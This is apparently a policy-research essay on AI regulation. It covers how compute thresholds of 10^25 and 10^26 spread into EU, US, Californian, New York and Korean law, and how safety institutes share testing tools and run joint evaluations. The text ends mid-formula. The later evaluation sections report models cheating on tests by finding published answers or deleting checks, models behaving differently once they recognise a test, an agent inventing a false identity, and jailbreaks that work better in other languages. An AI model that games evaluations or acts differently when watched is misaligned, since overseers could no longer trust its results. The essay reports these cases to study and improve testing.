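A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models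 use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶, which the same model would reach with about 83 trillion tokens. A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware and the length of the training run. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ in 104 days.

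The formula works best for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Every attempt uses compute, but a developer may discard most of them, so calculating the total compute requires records that only the developer has.

The laws also differ in what they count as training compute. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, published by the California Department of Technology, includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore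 have a higher total under the EU law than under California's.

### Why the two figures differ

The executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. It gave no reason for the figure. Public estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would therefore have exempted existing models and covered the next generation, which made sense for a rule meant to give the government early notice. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

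European lawmakers agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, which was low enough to include models already on the market. Their recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the figure as an initial threshold. According to the rest of the recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and benchmarks should supplement it. Under the Act, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and it is up to the provider to argue that it poses no systemic risk. Under the American rule, the threshold alone determined whether a company had to report.

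### How the American figure outlived the American order

California's legislature was the first to borrow the American figure. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill in an online collection of AI laws, shows that the bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

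Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, he also insisted that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

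New York's legislature put 10²⁶ in the RAISE Act, which at first had a $100 million cost test like that of SB 1047. The final agreement replaced the cost test with a revenue test like California's. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10²⁶ and added criteria on how advanced and how risky a system is.

| Text | Compute threshold | Additional test | Fate |
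|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | 10²⁵ | None, but smaller models can be designated | In force |
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100m | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | None based on company size | Withdrawn May 2025 |
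| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m, after amendment | Enacted |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree, January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Criteria on technology and risk | In force |

The executive order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Two legislatures could choose the same power of ten by chance, since there were few plausible candidates, but they are much less likely to choose the same phrase that way. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills, which explains how the phrase passed from the first to the second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also names the executive order as the inspiration for the high thresholds in American bills.

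Neither Californian bill, however, copied the lower threshold for biological models, although biological weapons are among the main dangers these laws address. One possible reason is that a threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered university laboratories and small biotechnology firms, which might have fought the bills.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Korean decree all adopted the order's figure of 10²⁶ after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government had also used the figure in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) says the rule applied 10²⁶ to "controlled models". The Trump administration withdrew that rule too, but two American states and South Korea have the figure in force or on the statute book.

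The figure clearly no longer depended on the authority of the order behind it. A legislator who wants a compute threshold has to choose a number, and one that companies and lawyers already know is easier to defend than a new one. This is imitation under uncertainty, in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. It is weaker evidence of lock-in, because until late 2026 nobody with the power to change the number had seriously tried to and found it too difficult. A high threshold was also politically convenient, since it exempted almost every company from the law.

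### Does more compute mean more danger?

Both figures are based on the assumption that the models that took the most compute to train most need attention. That was reasonable in 2023. Larger training runs had produced better models for years, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such runs, calls compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan's remark that many had used "considerably less" and reported a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the totals included reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves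 room for exceptions, and thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

This is strong evidence against 10²⁶ as a boundary for the frontier, because it comes from the developer that did the training. Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. But some of the law's duties apply model by model. For example, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a model below 10²⁶ does not legally count as one. A model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be well above the AI Act's threshold. In 2023 the gap between the two thresholds mostly determined whether a law reached existing models or only future ones, but by 2026 it could determine whether a law reached some of the best models in the world.

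The main reason is that developers have learned to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and uses it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The tenfold gap between the American and European figures would equal about 15 months of progress.

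These sums are rough, since efficiency gains vary by task and are hard to measure. The gains also help the companies with the most computing power, which can use the better methods in larger runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to what a model can do, even if the computing power a company owns remains a good guide to whether it will lead.

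Efficiency may now be improving even faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 base models. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The figures include each model's date but not its compute, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. But the usual scaling laws predict diminishing returns to compute, which makes it hard to attribute such an acceleration to hardware alone.

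Training after the first stage also affects capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent in the best models' progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

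The laws in California and the European Union count the operations used in reinforcement learning. But they give every operation equal weight, although some kinds of training may add much more capability per operation than others. They also leave out the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release, even though a model that can work longer on a hard problem may solve it when it would otherwise fail.

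A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that this can transfer powerful capabilities for a fraction of the original compute, and that data quality and training methods also matter. The New York bill of June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but SB 53 has no such rule.

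All this evidence concerns what models can do, but danger also depends on other things, such as safeguards and access to the weights. A very capable model behind good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download, so even a better measure of capability would not be enough to judge how dangerous a model is.

### The defence of a cheap first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds have not claimed that the thresholds measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to identify models that might be risky, then require the developers to notify regulators and evaluate the models. The evaluations, not the amount of training compute, would inform the choice of safeguards. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

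The best argument for such a filter is that it can be applied before training starts. Training a large model takes months of planning and a big allocation of chips, so the developer knows in advance roughly how many operations it will use. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model, and by then its weights could be stolen. The calculation also takes the developer almost no work, and small firms can see at once that the rule does not apply to them.

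How well this defence works depends on which mistakes the filter makes. A harmless model above the threshold only means some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, but a dangerous one below it may never get the closer look. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California has no equivalent power, so the defence fits the European law better than the Californian one.

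Until recently, many experts worried more about covering too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Similarly, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the state's yearly review as a guard against the law gradually covering more developers.

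The 2026 evidence suggests the opposite error, and both errors can occur together. LawAI, a legal research institute, had warned California's expert group on frontier models that a threshold might cover models that no longer deserved attention while missing others that did. That could now be happening, if ordinary models from wasteful developers cross 10²⁶ while excellent ones from efficient developers do not. Raising the threshold would exempt some of the ordinary models, but it would also exempt even more of the excellent ones.

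Kaplan's post also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check the number. Public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, so anyone relying on them could have wrongly thought a model was above 10²⁶. A developer can easily calculate its own total, but a regulator needs the developer's records to verify it.

### Have governments used the clauses for changing the number?

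The European Commission has the strongest powers. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that it can amend the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, data quality and number of users.

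The Commission had not changed the figure of 10²⁵ by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. Lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but they did not change this one. They may have been satisfied with it, since 10²⁵ still covers most of the models that people worry about. No designation of a model below that threshold is widely known.

In California, the power to change the number became weaker from one version to the next. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. If it had not acted, the original 10²⁶ would have stayed in effect, whereas the bill's dollar amounts would have risen with inflation each year. An early version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Amendments replaced this power with a yearly report by the Department of Technology, according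 to a later California Assembly analysis. The department can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

Nobody has used this procedure yet. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first report. The department stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It can still consider the disclosure because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

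The law also sets criteria for the department to weigh, and most of them favour compute. The department should prefer definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law applies, that are simple to use and that outsiders can verify. A capability test does badly on the first two. The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

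That last criterion creates some of what Pierson calls coordination effects, since each new law that uses 10²⁶ gives California another reason to keep it. Companies have a similar interest in common definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers, and a developer subject to all three states' laws would rather do one calculation than three. The pressure on California to keep the number is fairly weak, however, because other thresholds are only one of several considerations, they include Europe's 10²⁵, and the legislature may ignore the department's advice.

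South Korea's compute threshold is the easiest to correct, at least in principle, because it is set in a decree and the government can replace it without returning to parliament.

### What could replace the number?

One alternative is to regulate companies by size. SB 53 already combines size with a compute threshold, placing heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and which either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. When it endorsed SB 53 nine months earlier, Anthropic had listed the 10²⁶ threshold as something lawmakers should build on. The later proposal would lower the American threshold to the European one and use the financial tests to exclude small companies.

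Revenue and research spending are hard to hide, and they don't fall when a company finds a more efficient way to train. But a financial test misses small companies with dangerous models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 competed with leading American models while staying below both compute thresholds, and a revenue test might not have covered DeepSeek either. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists more signs of size, including a company's value, the capital it has raised and its number of AI staff. It also includes the 10²⁶ threshold but lets a commission adjust the figure.

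A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, rather than an ever-growing number. The rule would do little about efficient models, because one company's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone else.

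Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Choosing a measure would be difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three weaknesses in using loss. It ignores gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before the more capable o3. A developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

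Kaplan therefore wants developers to track loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would describe a model more fully than an operation count. But the results would arrive later and depend on disputed tests, and a developer could train a model to score badly. Lawmakers could keep compute as the early trigger and add capability tests afterwards, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024. The AI Act, unlike SB 53, already has a legal basis for this combination.

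California may make the number matter less in another way. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the legislature adopted them in that form, a developer could no longer avoid all state safety standards by staying below 10²⁶, even if the number remained in the law.

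## Have shared testing tools and risk lists made early choices harder to leave?

A testing regime may be harder to replace than a compute threshold. A government can change a threshold by rewriting one line of a law or decree, but a testing regime consists of software, test questions, trained staff and earlier results. Under the regime that spread from Britain and the United States, an institute tests a model before its release, with the developer's permission. It checks whether the model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether the model might escape human control.

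### Where did the list of risks come from?

The risk list is slightly older than the institutes. By September 2023, ARC Evals had tested models for self-copying, and Anthropic's first policy covered weapons of mass destruction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models it covered partly by three dangers: making such weapons easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The UK institute's founding paper followed three days later, and OpenAI's framework in December. The officials and researchers behind these documents formed a small circle, and no single document is clearly the source of the list.

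Some risks dropped out, including discrimination and privacy in the UK institute's early tests and persuasion in OpenAI's main framework. One reason may be that a new institute starts with existing tests. Scoring whether a model can find a flaw in a program is much easier than scoring whether it gradually weakens trust in elections.

The list has changed, however. The Network's three joint tests covered privacy, fraud, intellectual property and cyberattack, among other subjects, but not chemical or biological weapons or loss of control. Governments can probably exchange questions about tax evasion more easily than questions about pathogens. Bias was also a candidate topic for the third test, according to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, but the members chose others. The United States has moved in the opposite direction. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking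 powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking capabilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

### Inspect and its users

In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own evaluations. In an Inspect test, a dataset contains the tasks and correct answers, a solver runs the model on each task, and a scorer marks the result. In a typical hacking test, known as "capture the flag", the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text. The solver gives the model its instructions and tools, and the scorer checks whether the model submits the right string.

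Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped that Inspect would be "a building block" for other institutes, research organisations and universities, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Many evaluators have since adopted it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR built its own testing platform on Inspect, and that Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, gave up its in-house software after a three-month trial. Other government institutions also use it, though the UK institute does not name them. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. The UK institute has an interest in quoting satisfied users of its own product, but Apollo's decision to abandon software it had already built is good evidence that Inspect saved it work.

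Each new user makes Inspect somewhat more useful to the next. Contributors add tests and fix faults, and people who learn the software at one organisation can use that skill at another. UK AISI started its collection of tests partly because evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement. In 2026 the institute published the methods and some of the infrastructure around Inspect, such as ways to isolate dangerous code and run very large models. It suggested that other organisations could use this guide to build "their own AISI". A new institute that follows it avoids much of the set-up work but starts with British testing methods.

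### What would a country lose by using something else?

If all ten members of the Network ran the same tests on the same software with the same settings, any two could compare their results directly, giving 45 possible pairs. A member that switched to an incompatible system alone would lose all nine of its comparisons, while each of the others would lose only one. If five members switched together, each would still have four partners. The first country to leave would therefore lose the most, which is the kind of coordination effect that Pierson describes.

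The country would also have to rewrite tests it had been getting for free, retrain staff, and retest old models if it wanted to compare them with new ones. This would be hardest for small institutes that rely on tests from abroad, as Japan's institute planned to do.

But governments can avoid much of this difficulty because the code is open. Inspect's licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell the software, as TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explains, and users can add their own methods as packages written in Python. A government that disliked the British choice of risks could keep the software and write different tests. If the UK institute closed or changed direction, other users could keep developing the code.

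Rival tools have also survived. Singapore uses its own toolkit, Moonshot, and Japan AISI released an open-source "AI Safety Evaluation Environment" in September 2025, more than a year after Inspect appeared. Japan AISI (2026) built the tool around its own evaluation guide, whose ten headings include verifiability, meaning that people can check a system at every stage from training to use. So Inspect's lead did not stop Japan AISI from building a tool around a different list. In the urn model, this looks more like a stable mix of colours than one colour taking over.

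### Three joint tests

The Network's joint tests show how much comparability there really is. Members ran them mainly to improve testing methods and warned against treating the results as judgments on particular models.

| Results published | Models | Languages | Tasks | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | Inspect and Moonshot |
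| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks; cyberattack (Mistral Large only) | Moonshot, with Inspect for cyberattack |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyberattack | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyberattack, all carried out by agents | Moonshot, with Inspect for cyberattack |

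The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, in the first test, the same model scored 96.4 per cent on school mathematics when the US centre tested it, 94.8 when the UK institute did and 89.9 when Singapore did. The teams had set different limits on answer length, and their programs had extracted the final number from the model's text in different ways. After the three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

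The reading test produced a wider gap, though this time nobody had made a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. If a law had set a threshold at 80, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two. To get comparable results, the institutes have to agree on how hard to try to get the best out of a model, as well as on which benchmark to use.

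For the second test, the members agreed on their instructions for the cyberattack tasks in advance and ran the tasks on Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) concluded that this saved time and made the results easier to analyse. In the other part of the exercise, members translated some 6,000 prompts to check whether safeguards worked outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. Protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, was the weakest. Human reviewers also found errors by the AI model that had graded the answers, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu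 and Farsi.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, cites the joint test in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that models may be easier to misuse in some languages. Nine of the Network's ten members pooled their native speakers for the test, which a single institute would have struggled to produce.

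The third test dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model handled about 46 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks acceptably and the other about 23 per cent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. The Canadian team found the reverse problem in Farsi, where some agents resisted malicious instructions apparently because they could not carry them out. The team expected such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

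AI graders were worse at grading agents than conversations. Depending on the language, the two graders disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of the agent tasks. They were usually too lenient, for example passing an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. An institute that can't trust automated grading must pay people to read the results.

In the cyberattack part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two public sets of tasks. The choice of task set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. The US centre was not among the listed participants, but the Network still benefited from its shared code, because the other institutes used the centre's version of one task set, Cybench.

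### From shared practice to technical standards

In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and let software mark the answers. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, choose a suitable test, record all their settings and keep full logs. It also recommends that they refine their instructions on one part of a test and report results only from another, to avoid fitting the instructions to the questions used to measure the model. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 75 for tuning and 25 for the final score.

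The guidance leaves out most of the methods on which judgements about severe danger depend. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it does not explain how to interpret results. The members have agreed first where the least is at stake, which is understandable because the simpler methods are also the most mature. Practice in the more important areas is therefore still open to change. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will look at agents next.

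In February 2026 the members listed five open questions, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Three of them now have at least a first answer. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. France's advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision the test is meant to inform. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details could help an attacker or spoil the test. The members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, or on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. That last question matters for the inherited list because evaluators who had to provide a risk model would have to justify each risk they test for.

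Institutes influence technical standards by writing drafts that others build on, before national delegations negotiate and vote in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Network's guidance is not a formal standard of this kind, but it relies heavily on a draft from NIST, the agency that hosts the US centre. The centre, then called CAISI, said that the members' early consensus reflected many of its efforts and promised to keep advocating American interests (CAISI, 2026). The guidance also names Inspect and Moonshot as suitable software. Britain, Singapore and the United States had all invested early, and their work became the starting point for the other members.

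A law could make these practices harder to leave. The European code of practice already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a company that followed the Network's guidance could readily argue that its tests met that requirement. But the code does not prescribe particular software, so a developer using another tool could make the same argument. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* presents the guidance to Australian readers as advice.

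### Does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

Testing before release is useful only if the results help predict what a model will do afterwards, and some results do this better than others. A model that breaks into a practice network without help has that ability, whether or not it thought it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have been given poor instructions, or may have held back. Tests of how a model tends to behave are the least reliable, since a model that behaves well under observation might not do so elsewhere.

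Models can also cheat on tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US centre, CAISI, gives examples from Cybench. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three of the benchmark's hacking challenges by finding published solutions online, and the company's o3 model did so once. The testers found no such case among the other models they checked. These numbers are small, but the solutions were online because Cybench is public, and the Network used Cybench in both its second and third tests. Other models have deleted the checks they were failing or found answer files that testers had left behind.

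A model that recognises a test can distort the results in the other direction. In the Network's third exercise, an agent complied with a request to invent a false identity and apply for a social security number, while warning that such "simulations" called for responsibility. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to recognise that its surroundings were artificial. In many of them, the obvious cause was that the simulated tools did not behave like real ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does, which is more worrying than the remarks alone.

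Institutes have responded mostly by making tests harder to cheat and closer to real use. The Network now advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless a task needs it, isolate the test environment, and use AI tools whose accuracy humans have checked to search the logs for cheating. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this along with the score. But the members acknowledge that a model may notice without mentioning it and that measuring this is still a research problem, so for now a log with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model believed the task was real.

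Even an honest result applies only to the conditions of the test. In 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so the testers did not need its developer to grant them access. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. CAISI notes that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the models can do at their most capable than of what an ordinary user could get from them.

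### Comparable results and shared blind spots

Common methods let institutes check one another's work, divide up expensive tasks and follow a model's abilities over time. They can also lead every institute to miss the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each institute has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If ten institutes worked independently, the chance that all would miss it would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that half of the 20 per cent comes from a flaw in a test that they all use. The chance that all ten miss the ability is then at least 10 per cent, and adding more institutes that use the same test cannot bring it below that.

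In one shared hacking task from the third joint testing exercise, agents were told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". The error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment occurred in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that the models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but that the faults may have made them look less capable. Any institute that used the same tasks without reading the logs would have repeated the error.

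The first exercise shows why some disagreement is useful. Singapore's low mathematics score led the three teams to look for a fault, and they found one. Had they all used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low and taken their agreement as confirmation. The Network saved time in the second exercise by fixing common instructions at the start, but this removed part of that check. It still kept some variation. Australia and Japan reran tests on their own systems in the second exercise, and France tried a different model and different grading instructions in the third.

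Most of the danger comes from sharing tests and assumptions rather than software. Two institutes that run Cybench will both inherit its faults even if they use different software, whereas two that use Inspect can still ask a model completely different questions. Institutes could keep a common format for logs and scores, run a small set of identical tests for comparison, and require each member to design others separately. Some of those would have to stay private so that models could not find the answers. The common tests would still be necessary because outsiders could not fully check the private ones.

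Independent evaluators have proposed something similar for companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, but that many questions remain about the science and the testers' independence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier company to bring in several independent organisations with different expertise and to let them publish where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's own staff. Publishing these differences would help expose errors that only some testers make, but it would not reveal a risk that none of them thought to test for.

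## Was it copying, or the same answer to the same problem?

By August 2026, at least twelve jurisdictions, including Britain and the United States, had an AI safety institute or something close to one. The obvious explanation is that governments copied one another. But each might have settled on a small technical body independently, because they all had to deal with the same few developers and most had few officials who understood the models. The same advisers might also have recommended such a body to several governments, which would make the designs similar even if no government copied another.

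State guidance on AI in American schools shows all three processes at work. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined official documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Nearly all of them (97 per cent) covered data privacy and academic integrity, where existing rules gave every state much the same problem. The non-profit TeachAI acted as a shared adviser. Seventy-eight per cent of the documents cited its work, and some states reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. States also copied directly from one another, as when Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington state. Statistical tests found no relationship between the states' priorities and their populations, resources or politics, which counts against the idea that each state designed guidance for its own circumstances. With only 36 documents, however, the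 tests could have missed small or moderate differences.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Imitation | Same problem | Same advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoption follows contact with an earlier adopter | Adoptions follow a shared shock, such as the release of ChatGPT | Adoptions follow the advisers' reports or visits |
| Wording | Later texts repeat unusual phrases from an earlier adopter | Texts share only ordinary technical terms | Texts share phrases that first appeared in the advisers' documents |
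| Citations | Officials cite the earlier adopter | Officials cite domestic needs | Officials cite the same outside reports |
| Personnel | Staff come from the earlier body | Each government recruits separately | The same experts advise several governments |
| Features that make no local sense | Survive from the original | Rare | Survive from the advisers' template |

Unusual wording shared by two laws is much stronger evidence of copying than a lack of legal powers shared by two institutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying and independent choice seem equally likely at first. If two institutes both lack legal powers, a copy would certainly lack them, but perhaps 80 per cent of governments acting alone would have left them out too. The odds of copying are then 1 to 0.8, a probability of about 56 per cent. If two laws share an unusual phrase that half of all copiers would keep, but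 only one independent drafter in a hundred would choose, the odds are 50 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. Even then, both drafters may have taken the phrase from a third document.

The "same problem" explanation also requires that governments saw the same problem. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, argue that they did not, since some expect catastrophic harms, others expect lost jobs, and the United Arab Emirates sees AI mainly as a way to industrialise. They therefore expect institutions to become less alike. If governments' views do differ in this way, similar institutes are harder to explain without some copying or shared advice. But most of the governments that founded institutes had already agreed on the risks at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so their views differed less than those of governments in general.

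### How researchers separate the explanations

Event-history models estimate how quickly governments that lack a policy adopt it. A common form is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b·x + c·n(t))

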